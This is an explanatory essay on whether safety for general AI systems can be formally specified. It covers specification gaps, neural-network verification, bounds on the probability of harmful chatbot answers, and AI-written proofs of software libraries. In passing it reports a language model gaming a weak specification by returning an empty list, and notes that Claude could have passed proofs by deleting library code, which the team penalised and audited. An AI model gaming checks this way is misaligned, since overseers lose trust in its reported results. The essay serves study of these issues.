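# Can safety for general AI systems be specified with mathematical precision?

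## What a formal specification is, and what the question asks

A formal specification is a statement in mathematics or code that determines whether each possible behaviour of a computer system is acceptable. Formal verification is the practice of proving, by rules a machine can check, that a system meets such a specification. It is still rare in ordinary software because, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues note in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), it takes much more human labour than programming.

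Some AI safety researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems. Such a proof would need a safety specification, which is a formal specification that defines the absence of unacceptable harm rather than good performance. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write one for a large AI system that acts in the open world. Their debate uses terms from ordinary software, which a very small program can illustrate.

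### Sorting a list

A sorting program takes a list of numbers, such as 3, 1, 2, and returns the same numbers in increasing order. The program is the system, and its behaviour is the output it gives for each input. A natural first specification is "the output is in order". A formal version has to define "in order" without relying on the reader's good sense. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), does this with three rules. The empty list is sorted. Any list with one element is sorted. A longer list is sorted if its first element is no larger than its second and everything from the second element onwards is sorted. Together the rules define a predicate, a function that returns yes or no for an object, and this one covers every list.

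A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof that it does so would be valid. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what a verifier cannot catch. The specification lacks a second clause requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains exactly the same items, each the same number of times. In the textbook's full definition, a function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list L, f(L) is a permutation of L and f(L) is sorted. The permutation clause alone would not be enough either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

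Testing cannot establish a claim about all lists, because there are infinitely many. A proof can, by following the way the program works. Insertion sort sets the first element aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first element where it belongs. The textbook's exercises first ask for a proof that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. Sorting the empty list returns the empty list, which is sorted. Sorting a list of one element inserts that element into the empty list, sorting a list of two inserts an element into a sorted list of one, and so on, so the output is sorted whatever the list's length. A similar argument shows that no step loses or adds an item. Quinn Dougherty, a formal-methods researcher and a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, explains in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) that this works because a few construction rules generate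 the whole infinite collection, so it is enough to reason about the rules.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Rocq, that checks every step of a formal proof. Anyone can write the proof, including an AI system that may not be honest. The research group Epoch AI relies on this in a 2026 benchmark of open mathematical problems, where a model must prove or disprove conjectures stated in Lean. The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) draws a lesson for AI oversight, which is that a person can check the short, readable statement and leave the long, mechanical checking of the proof to the machine. This saves effort, but much then depends on getting the statement right.

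### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a formal specification says and what its authors meant. Write I for the set of behaviours the authors intended and S for the set the specification admits. The gap is closed when S = I. If S contains something outside I, the specification is too weak, like the one that admits the empty list. If I contains something outside S, it is too strong. (The literature also uses "sound" and "complete" here, but Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) attach the two words to opposite failures.)

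A specification of sorting is too strong if it requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before. No program can meet both this requirement and the permutation clause, because the list 3, 3, 1 has no strictly increasing rearrangement. Mistakes like this tend to be noticed because the proof keeps failing. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) points out that someone repairing a broken proof is not allowed to change the theorem, so difficulty with the proof can mean that the theorem is false. When a specification is too weak, there is no such warning, because the proof succeeds, often more easily than it should.

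Bursuc and colleagues found a real specification that a wrong program could satisfy. Their benchmark holds 12,504 formal specifications for a task they call vericoding, which is to write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. One specification, taken from an earlier benchmark, was meant to express "sort the list and remove duplicates". It required the result to be sorted, and it required, for every number x, that x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and appears exactly once in the result. A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list, with a proof, and Lean accepted it. When the result is empty, "x is in the result" and "x appears exactly once in the result" are both false for every x, so the equivalence holds. Any increasing selection from the input, without repeats, would also have passed. The fix is to require separately that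 x is in the result exactly when x is in the input, and that nothing in the result appears twice. The file also included a test case with the expected answer 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, which an empty list fails, but the test was not part of the specification and so had no bearing on the proof.

Other specifications have similar flaws. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals. Expert review does not reliably catch such flaws. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required everything in the result to occur in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. But it did not require every shared element to appear, so an empty list would again satisfy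 it.

Sometimes the English request is ambiguous before anyone formalises it. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Formalising the request is useful because it forces a choice between the two, but the formula cannot show whether that choice is the one the user meant.

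### Learned systems and general systems

A learned system, such as a large language model, gets its behaviour from numerical weights set by training, not from rules written by a programmer. If someone trains a neural network to sort, the same specification still applies, since it mentions only inputs and outputs. The proof for insertion sort can't be reused, because it followed the layout of the code, where one small function inserts, another calls it, and the programmer could say what each was for. Nobody wrote the network's weights, and they come with no such division into parts.

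Dougherty regards the attempts to get round this as close to a failure. The attempt Dougherty takes most seriously is by Gross and colleagues, who in 2024 looked for compact proofs about small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even for a toy problem, the computation a proof required grew almost as the cube of the width of the network's internal vectors. Dougherty now calls applying formal methods to the learned component a "nonstarter". That judgement is about how much computation proofs require, and it leaves open what one would want to prove.

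Training also has some bearing on the specification, because people often train a system when they cannot write down the rules for a task. They may still be able to define success. Nobody can write down how to play chess superbly, but checkmate has an exact definition. For "give this person good advice", people have neither the rules nor an exact definition of success, so they use examples and ratings instead.

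The sorting specification begins "for every list", and what counts as a list is well defined. A specification for a general AI system, which can act across many domains its designers did not list in advance, would have to begin with something like "for every task and every situation", and nobody has catalogued those. Whether an action is acceptable also depends on the situation. Deleting a folder may be exactly what one user asked for and a disaster for another. The results that matter are also largely outside the computer, in what happens to people and property. Dougherty's hopes for specifications rest mainly on pure functions, which compute an output from an input and change nothing else. Dougherty considers specifications that also cover effects a matter for the far future.

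More capable systems also make a given gap between a specification and its purpose more dangerous. A human programmer asked to sort a list will not return an empty one, even if the specification allows it, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. In vericoding, the model gets the formula without the English description, and whatever satisfies the formula counts as success. Dougherty expects specifications of human values to have the same problem, because a strong enough search would find behaviour that satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose.

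### Four questions in one

"Can safety be specified with mathematical precision?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a correct specification exists. For sorting, it does. For safety, one might doubt that there is always a fact about which behaviours are acceptable, since people disagree and "unacceptable harm" may have no sharp boundary. If there is such a fact in every case, a correct specification exists in principle, as a huge table listing each possible behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. The table would be finite because a digital machine has only finitely many possible behaviours over a fixed period in a fixed set of circumstances.

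Nobody could write that table, so discovering a specification is a separate question. People need one short enough to write and read, and it is unclear how much they would have to understand to produce it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth also uses sorting in arguing about this.

Another problem is validation, which means establishing that a specification is the right one. Software Foundations tells students that they cannot prove this, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* explains that a machine can compare two formulas, but no automatic check can compare a formula with the set of intended behaviours, because only the user knows that set.

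People can still gather evidence that a specification is right. The textbook suggests stating it in two different ways and proving them equivalent. It does this for "sorted", comparing neighbours in one definition and every pair of positions in the other. This technique catches mistakes in either version, but not an omission that both share. The empty list satisfies both definitions, so the equivalence proof would not have revealed the need for a permutation clause.

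Amster and colleagues built a tool to check whether a formal specification matches the original request. One language model translates the specification back into English without having seen the request, and a second model compares the two English texts. On a test set of textbook programs and competition mathematics, they averaged the share of faithful specifications the tool passed and the share of faulty ones it flagged, and got between 88% and 93%, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw the request and the specification together scored between 80% and 84%. The improvement is substantial and may be very useful for checking code, but the tool still has an error rate of roughly one in ten on problems whose intended meaning is about as clear as it can be. By design, all 182 faulty program specifications in the test set passed formal verification.

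The last question is whether anyone can show that a real system meets a given specification. No general method can decide this for every program, but people can often prove it for particular programs, such as insertion sort. Learned systems make this harder, for the reasons above. If a system acts in the world, the proof must also rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the world.

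In the vericoding case, a correct specification existed and was easy to find, and the check succeeded, but validation went wrong. With a neural network trained to sort, only checking is hard. For a general AI system, all four questions are open, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

### Dougherty's three cases

Dougherty's *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* (2021), an essay on whether experts in proof software could help prevent an AI catastrophe, offers an earlier and coarser division into three scenarios. Under formally specifiable safety, people someday write down what a safe AI is, in mathematics or philosophy, and then find a version that a computer can work with. Under informally specifiable safety, they write it down but no computational version is possible. Under nonspecifiable safety, they never write it down.

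Formal verification applies only to safety properties that can be formally specified, because a verifier checks a formula in a fixed logic. A treatise on harm might be entirely correct and still contain nothing that Lean could check a system against. The same is true of a mathematical definition on paper if nobody can express its terms in a form the software handles.

Dougherty doubted that there was a deep difference between formal and informal specifiability. Dougherty did not think one could justify the strong claim that something can be mathematically precise and yet, in principle, beyond the reach of every proof tool. The difference might be a matter of tooling and effort, in which case "intractably" formal would be more accurate than "informal", though clumsier. Dougherty thought the distinction still mattered in practice, since a tenfold increase in engineering work is enough to make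 a project fail. But if effort is the only difference, what counts as informal can change as the tools improve.

Rohin Shah summarised the essay in the *Alignment Newsletter* that year and observed that nobody seemed to expect safety to be formally specifiable in practice. He included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose stated mission was to build provably beneficial systems, because he placed its talk of proofs in the informal case, which still allows for mathematics. One commenter on the essay argued that safety properties written in code are valuable even without proofs, because a computer can then search for counterexamples. Another replied that clean properties of that sort don't exist, and preferred to test systems against learned models of what is safe, while accepting that those models would be good but imperfect.

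The three cases miss some distinctions that the four questions draw. "Nonspecifiable" covers both a world in which no correct specification exists and one in which it exists but nobody finds it, and more research could help only in the second. Validation is also missing, because the formally specifiable case presupposes that what people wrote down is right. Dougherty's later essay comes closer to it by distinguishing two ways a verified system can fail. The program can depart from its specification, which a proof rules out, or it can follow a wrong specification exactly, which Dougherty calls the world-spec gap.

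## Specifications of what a model may output

The easiest specifications to write for a learned system mention only its inputs and outputs, as the sorting specification does. For neural networks, researchers have worked mostly on one of these, local robustness. A classifier f is a program that assigns a label f(x) to each input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values. It is locally robust at a particular x if it gives the same label to every input within some distance ε of x, meaning that f(x′) = f(x) whenever each coordinate of x′ differs from the same coordinate of x by at most ε. Researchers study this property because people can often change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a human viewer to notice.

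### Proving robustness

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how such a proof works. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5. If each coordinate can move by up to ε, the worst change lowers x₁ by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε, and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces it by another ε. The score therefore stays positive if 3ε is less than 0.5, so for any ε below about 0.167, the answer is "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in range. This limit is exact, because any larger ε allows a negative score. At ε = 0.2, for example, the input (0.3, 0.7) is in range and its score is −0.1.

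Neural networks put nonlinear units between their linear steps. A common one, the ReLU, turns a number z into max(0, z), so it has two states, passing its input on or outputting zero. If every unit's state is known, the whole network is linear and the calculation above works. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

Verification tools avoid most of these cases by working with ranges. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. The sum equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but the range is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the tool splits the inputs into x ≥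 0 and x ≤ 0, one term is zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. The best tools alternate between bounding and splitting, and they fail when a proof needs more splits than they have time for.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such failures. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A unit computing max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the example clause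 fails and 0 when it holds, so one unit per clause is enough to detect every failure. A few more units exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input makes every clause hold solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all such puzzles.

### What size of network verifiers can handle

The worst case may not be typical, and the competition tests tools on networks people might use. Each tool gets the same networks, specifications and time limits. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. α,β-CROWN builds on research papers going back to 2018, whereas a team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent.

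In this competition, a network's parameter count (its number of weights) was a poor guide to how hard its specifications were to prove. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, though some of these let only a single pixel change. Transformers were much harder. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 specifications for two image transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which the benchmark's designers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. The official results list another tool, ACT, as proving all 200, but that figure may be unreliable. The organisers normally penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed the images for which a standard attack could find one. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's results elsewhere as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

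Networks that allow such proofs also tend to be less accurate. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers for provable robustness on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale in each colour value, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. A network of the same design trained to withstand 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove 35.5%. Across the benchmark's six networks, about 5% of proof attempts ran out of time even with 1,000 seconds each.

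Verification is further off for language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with models of up to about two billion parameters and found that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model, so they analysed one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which ran its tests on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), also obtains its guarantees for individual attention layers. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues covered only toy transformers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), however, predicts that progress will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

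Text also makes the specification harder to write. A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, and replacing one word may leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. Ladner and Althoff use the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. For each word in a sentence, they take the region spanned by the numbers for its synonyms and require the model to behave well throughout that region. Many points in the region correspond to no word, and many sentences with the same meaning lie outside it. Real models may well fail even this limited specification. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases.

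### The pedestrian problem

Local robustness requires a label to stay the same, but not to be correct. A classifier that labels every image "no pedestrian" is robust at every image for every ε, just as an empty list is always in order. The sorting specification needed a second clause to rule out the empty list. Here the second clause would have to be "the classifier outputs 'pedestrian' if and only if the image contains a pedestrian", but nobody can write a formula for an image that contains a pedestrian. The formula would have to use pixel values to accept a child half hidden by a parked car and a person in a wheelchair at dusk, but reject a life-size figure on a poster.

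This problem arises when the inputs don't measure the things the specification is about. A camera image has no input for "distance to the nearest pedestrian", so even a vision program written entirely by hand, without a neural network, would lack the same definition. In contrast, one of the oldest benchmarks in the competition is a set of neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their five inputs measure quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write ten properties directly in those terms. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the resulting problems, with less than two minutes for each.

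Instead, people usually have a collection of photographs labelled by humans. Local robustness extends each label to a small neighbourhood of its photograph and leaves everything between the neighbourhoods unconstrained. These neighbourhoods can be very small. In one benchmark in the competition, for cameras on indoor robots, the specifications allow the camera to move by around a hundredth of a millimetre. If ε were much larger, the allowed changes to the pixels could remove a distant pedestrian from the picture, and the label should then change too.

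One way around the missing definition is to specify how the whole vehicle must behave, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, and to derive from this what the camera software must get right. This requires a model of the vehicle's surroundings. Another way is to use a second network as the definition. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that does this for a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. The specification is meant to require that the vehicle appears at that distance, but the formula compares the requested distance with an estimate by another trained network. A proof therefore shows only that the estimate matches the request, which could be true even of a picture in which a person would see the vehicle at a different distance, or see no vehicle.

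### The probability of a harmful answer

A specification for a chatbot faces the same difficulty with the word "harmful". It also has to allow for chance, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution that it computes, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The usual approach starts with a harm predicate H, where H(y) = 1 if the answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prompt x, the quantity of interest is

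p = Pr[H(Y) = 1],

where Y is an answer drawn at random from the model given x. A requirement such as "p is at most one in a million" is then a formal specification of the model's behaviour on that prompt. In principle one could compute p exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers. In practice there are far too many possible answers to go through.

Sampling gives a statistical bound on p, the rate of harmful answers. If 10,000 answers are drawn independently, the chance that H marks none of them as harmful is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. This is what it means to say, after such a result, that p is at most about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model could still give 300 harmful answers per million. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million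 samples with no harmful answers.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on p, the probability of a harmful answer, that holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the way, which the model provides. They also assume that if the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation is too. If the model starts with a particular token with probability 0.01 and then produces a forbidden word with probability 0.02, that branch contributes 0.0002 to p. The bound is the sum over all the harmful branches found so far, which can never exceed p.

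To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and compare the model's average internal activity on the two groups. The difference gives a direction associated with harmful answers. Their algorithm then extends the partial answers that have both a high probability and activity in this direction. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still valid.

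They tried this on three models, with questions about the ingredients of an explosive, ways to rob a bank and software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total, which for sampling meant roughly 12 to 70 complete answers. The table shows the results at one setting (temperature 1, with each token chosen from the ten most likely).

| Model | Topic | 95% interval from sampling | Sound lower bound |
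|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive, "peaceful purposes" | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank | 0 to 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosive | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank | 2.4% to 21% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi | 0.6% to 16% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful answers but the search did, which proves that p is not zero. Developers can also use the answers the search returns to retrain the model. With Phi-4, the search found an odd and very unlikely opening token, "IAA", that led to harmful answers. In the last two rows, harmful answers were common enough to appear in a few dozen samples, and the lower bound from sampling is higher than the sound one by a factor of millions or more.

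Showing that a model meets a safety specification, though, requires an upper bound on the probability of harm. A lower bound can only prove a violation, which it does when it is above the permitted level. If the lower bound is 10⁻¹⁷, the true probability could still be 5%. In this comparison, the only upper bounds come from sampling.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound upper and lower bounds on p by tracking the probability of the answers not yet examined. If answers making up 60% of the probability are harmless, 5% are harmful and 35% are unexamined, then p lies between 5% and 40%. The method always extends the most likely unexamined beginning of an answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given level of thoroughness with fewer runs of the model. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts that combined a risky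 request with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe for a model if at most 10% of the model's answers broke the rule. On 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic language, Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 and provably risky on 54, with the rest undecided. Llama 3.3 70B was provably safe on one and provably risky on 279.

These are real guarantees for large models, and they take about two minutes per prompt to compute. But they allow one toxic answer in ten and cover only answers of up to 32 tokens, a sentence or two. To prove a rate below one in a million, the method would have to examine possible answers that make up all but a millionth of the total probability. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity prompts, an average of 22% was unexamined at the end. Longer answers make this worse, since the number of possible continuations multiplies with every token.

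### What the bounds leave out

All of these bounds are for a single prompt. Extending them to every prompt is hard because the number of prompts also multiplies with each added token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are ten tokens long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Wadhwa and colleagues instead draw prompts at random from a collection they built. They conclude with 95% confidence that, on at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy collection, each of the five models has more than a 10% chance of revealing a leaked email address. This is useful for comparing models, but someone trying to misuse a model isn't limited to the prompts in the collection.

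The bounds also treat each answer separately, whereas a model working as an agent takes many steps. If each step had an independent 0.03% chance of harm, a thousand steps would have a 26% chance of including at least one harmful step. Even this estimate is optimistic, because each step changes the text the model is responding to, and a guarantee for the original prompt does not carry over to the new one. A predicate that checks single outputs could also miss harm that comes only from a combination of steps, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email.

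Whether an answer is safe also depends on how it is used. Wadhwa and colleagues require a predicate that takes only the response as input, so a given dose of a medicine has to be acceptable for everyone or for no one, even though it may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. A predicate could also take the prompt as input, but the user may not have said that the medicine is for a child.

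The most serious gap is the correctness of H. In most of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, H was a list of words. For one of the questions about robbing a bank, the list included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned armed robbery would count as harmful, while a detailed plan to get in with a forged pass might not. The assumption that harm persists causes another problem. A model might quote a fraudulent email to explain how to recognise one, and if H marks the quotation as harmful, nothing in the explanation can change that classification.

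Learned classifiers cope better with such cases, and Wadhwa and colleagues use one for toxicity, but they acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees are relative to the predicate chosen. Rohin Shah calls this kind of definition "passing the buck". How much this matters depends on how many harmful answers the classifier misses. If it catches 90% of them, then 10,000 clean samples still bound the true rate at about 0.033%, hardly worse than before. If it catches only 1%, the bound is 3%. To estimate the classifier's catch rate, someone has to judge the answers by a standard other than H, but the classifier was used because there was no written standard.

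The share of harmful answers that a classifier catches can also change. If developers train a model until H no longer flags its answers, p falls whether the training removes the harmful answers or only those H can detect. A proof that H is locally robust would not distinguish these cases, because a classifier that labels every answer harmless is perfectly robust.

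## Specifications of ordinary software, and what machine-written proofs change

Proving properties of large neural networks is hard, even when the properties are well defined. Until recently, proofs about ordinary software were slow and expensive too. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that keeps programs separate from one another, took about two person-years to build and another twenty to verify, as Lim, Tu and colleagues note in *Pre-QED* (2026).

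Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since a proof checker makes it safe to let a language model write the proofs. Much of this has now happened. In July 2025, engineers at the blockchain developer Category spent four person-weeks proving one property of their system by hand. A year later, they expected AI agents to do more than 95% of such a proof, with less than a week of human work. Anthropic had a team of agents write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a little under two weeks and about six billion tokens. AI has also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, such as VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of it with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

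Lim and colleagues argue that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, writing for a company that sells verification, make the same argument in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). The largest body of evidence comes from a project on open-source code.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs call to do a common job, such as reading a file format. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Jason Gross, who worked on the compact proofs about transformers, co-wrote the paper.

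The team took the specifications for these libraries from fuzzing rather than writing them by hand. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, developers write a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random bytes to the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had harnesses for all 123 libraries.

Lim and colleagues describe a pipeline that turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The compiler adds checks that crash the program if it accesses memory it should not or does something the programming language leaves undefined, since such errors might otherwise go unnoticed. Software then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a statement for Claude to prove in Rocq.

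The statement is that the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This must hold for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system might give and every layout of memory. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The team applied this to 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). When Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library, the pipeline generates a new statement for the repaired version, and Claude proves the new statement. The final theorem covers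 only the repaired library, so it guarantees nothing for anyone still running the old version.

Claude could have made the theorems true by deleting code, because a library that does nothing never crashes. Similarly, an empty list satisfies a specification of sorting that only requires the output to be in order. The theorems do not rule this out, so the team penalised changes to the library, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged and audited every change.

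The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Lim and colleagues put a typical one at 600,000 lines of Rocq. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both put the whole project at about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion, but 180 million is much more plausible, because 239 proofs of typical length would total about 143 million lines.

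Rocq checks every line, but people still have to trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq itself along with the computer it runs on. The Linux model covers only single-threaded programs. RISC-V is also a limitation, since x86 processors are much more common. But about a week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Lim and colleagues also want to use fewer tokens per proof and to reuse proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

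### Why crashes are easy to specify

"The program never crashes" works as a specification for almost any program because it doesn't mention what the program is for. A computer already distinguishes a normal finish from a crash, and added checks extend this to memory errors. Software can therefore generate the specification for a library, whether it reads XML or decodes photographs. People also rarely dispute that a crash in such a library is a fault.

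Some harnesses contain stronger requirements. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and fail unless it gets the original back. A proof that this harness never fails shows that the round trip works for every input up to the size limit. But a library that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

No program can meet the obvious additional requirement that the compressed file always be smaller than the original. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two of the originals would share a compressed version, and the decompressor could not restore both. Users want a compressor that shortens the files they actually have, such as documents and pictures, but nobody can tell from the code which files those are.

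Engineers can prove more when someone has already written an exact standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on cryptography. People review the formal version of each standard and the main properties, and agents write the proofs. The first complete proofs cover two algorithms in preview versions of Windows: ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and SHA3, which computes short fingerprints of data. Even here, the specification falls short of what users want, which is assurance that an eavesdropper can't recover the key. That depends on whether a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, which a proof that the code follows the standard does not establish.

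Most programs have no exact standard. Python has a reference manual, but almost all Python code is run by a program called CPython, and Andrews and Zhang point out in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt memory, which anyone would call a fault. The manual offers little guidance on other odd cases, such as a program that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it, so someone has to decide what Python should do before they can say that CPython does it wrong.

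Writing specifications function by function is also slow. In a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust, contributors worked almost entirely by hand for the first year. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that they produced 694 harnesses with formal contracts, which state what a function requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return. Growth levelled off around October 2025, when the contracts covered only a small fraction of the library. A tool that generates harnesses automatically then increased their number about tenfold. Such a tool can determine how to call a function, but not what the function's author wanted it to return.

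Choosing Category's property took that kind of knowledge. The property is that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when the network executes it. It fits in one sentence, but it makes sense only for this system. The engineers chose it because they knew that a single transaction that could not pay its fees would stop the network from processing the block.

### A true theorem about a faulty library

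A fuzz harness calls a library in one way, and the resulting theorem covers only that way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small invented library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. It has functions to open the stream, read from it and close it, and it tracks the stream's length and the current position. If a caller asks for more bytes than remain, the read function should return only the remaining bytes, so the limit should be the length minus the position. The code mistakenly limits the request to the full length.

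The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The position is zero at the first read, so the length minus the position equals the length, and the mistake makes no difference. The theorem is true, and a prover can establish it for every input up to 64 MB.

Suppose another program opens a 64-byte stream and makes two requests for 40 bytes each. After the first read, 24 bytes remain. Because 40 is less than 64, the library still copies 40 bytes for the second request, and the last 16 come from whatever lies beyond the end of the stream in memory. Programs normally use such a library to read in pieces, so an ordinary program could run into this.

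Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions for using the library. One input might mean "open, read 40, read 40, close", and another might open several streams at once. A proof for all inputs would then cover all these uses. But a program that reads from a stream it never opened may crash because of its own bug, not one in the library, so the harness can't allow every list of instructions, and someone has to write down which uses are legal.

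Some of these rules are about order, such as the rule that a program must open a stream before reading from it. Lim and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. Other rules are about data, such as the rule that the caller must set aside enough memory for the number of bytes it requests.

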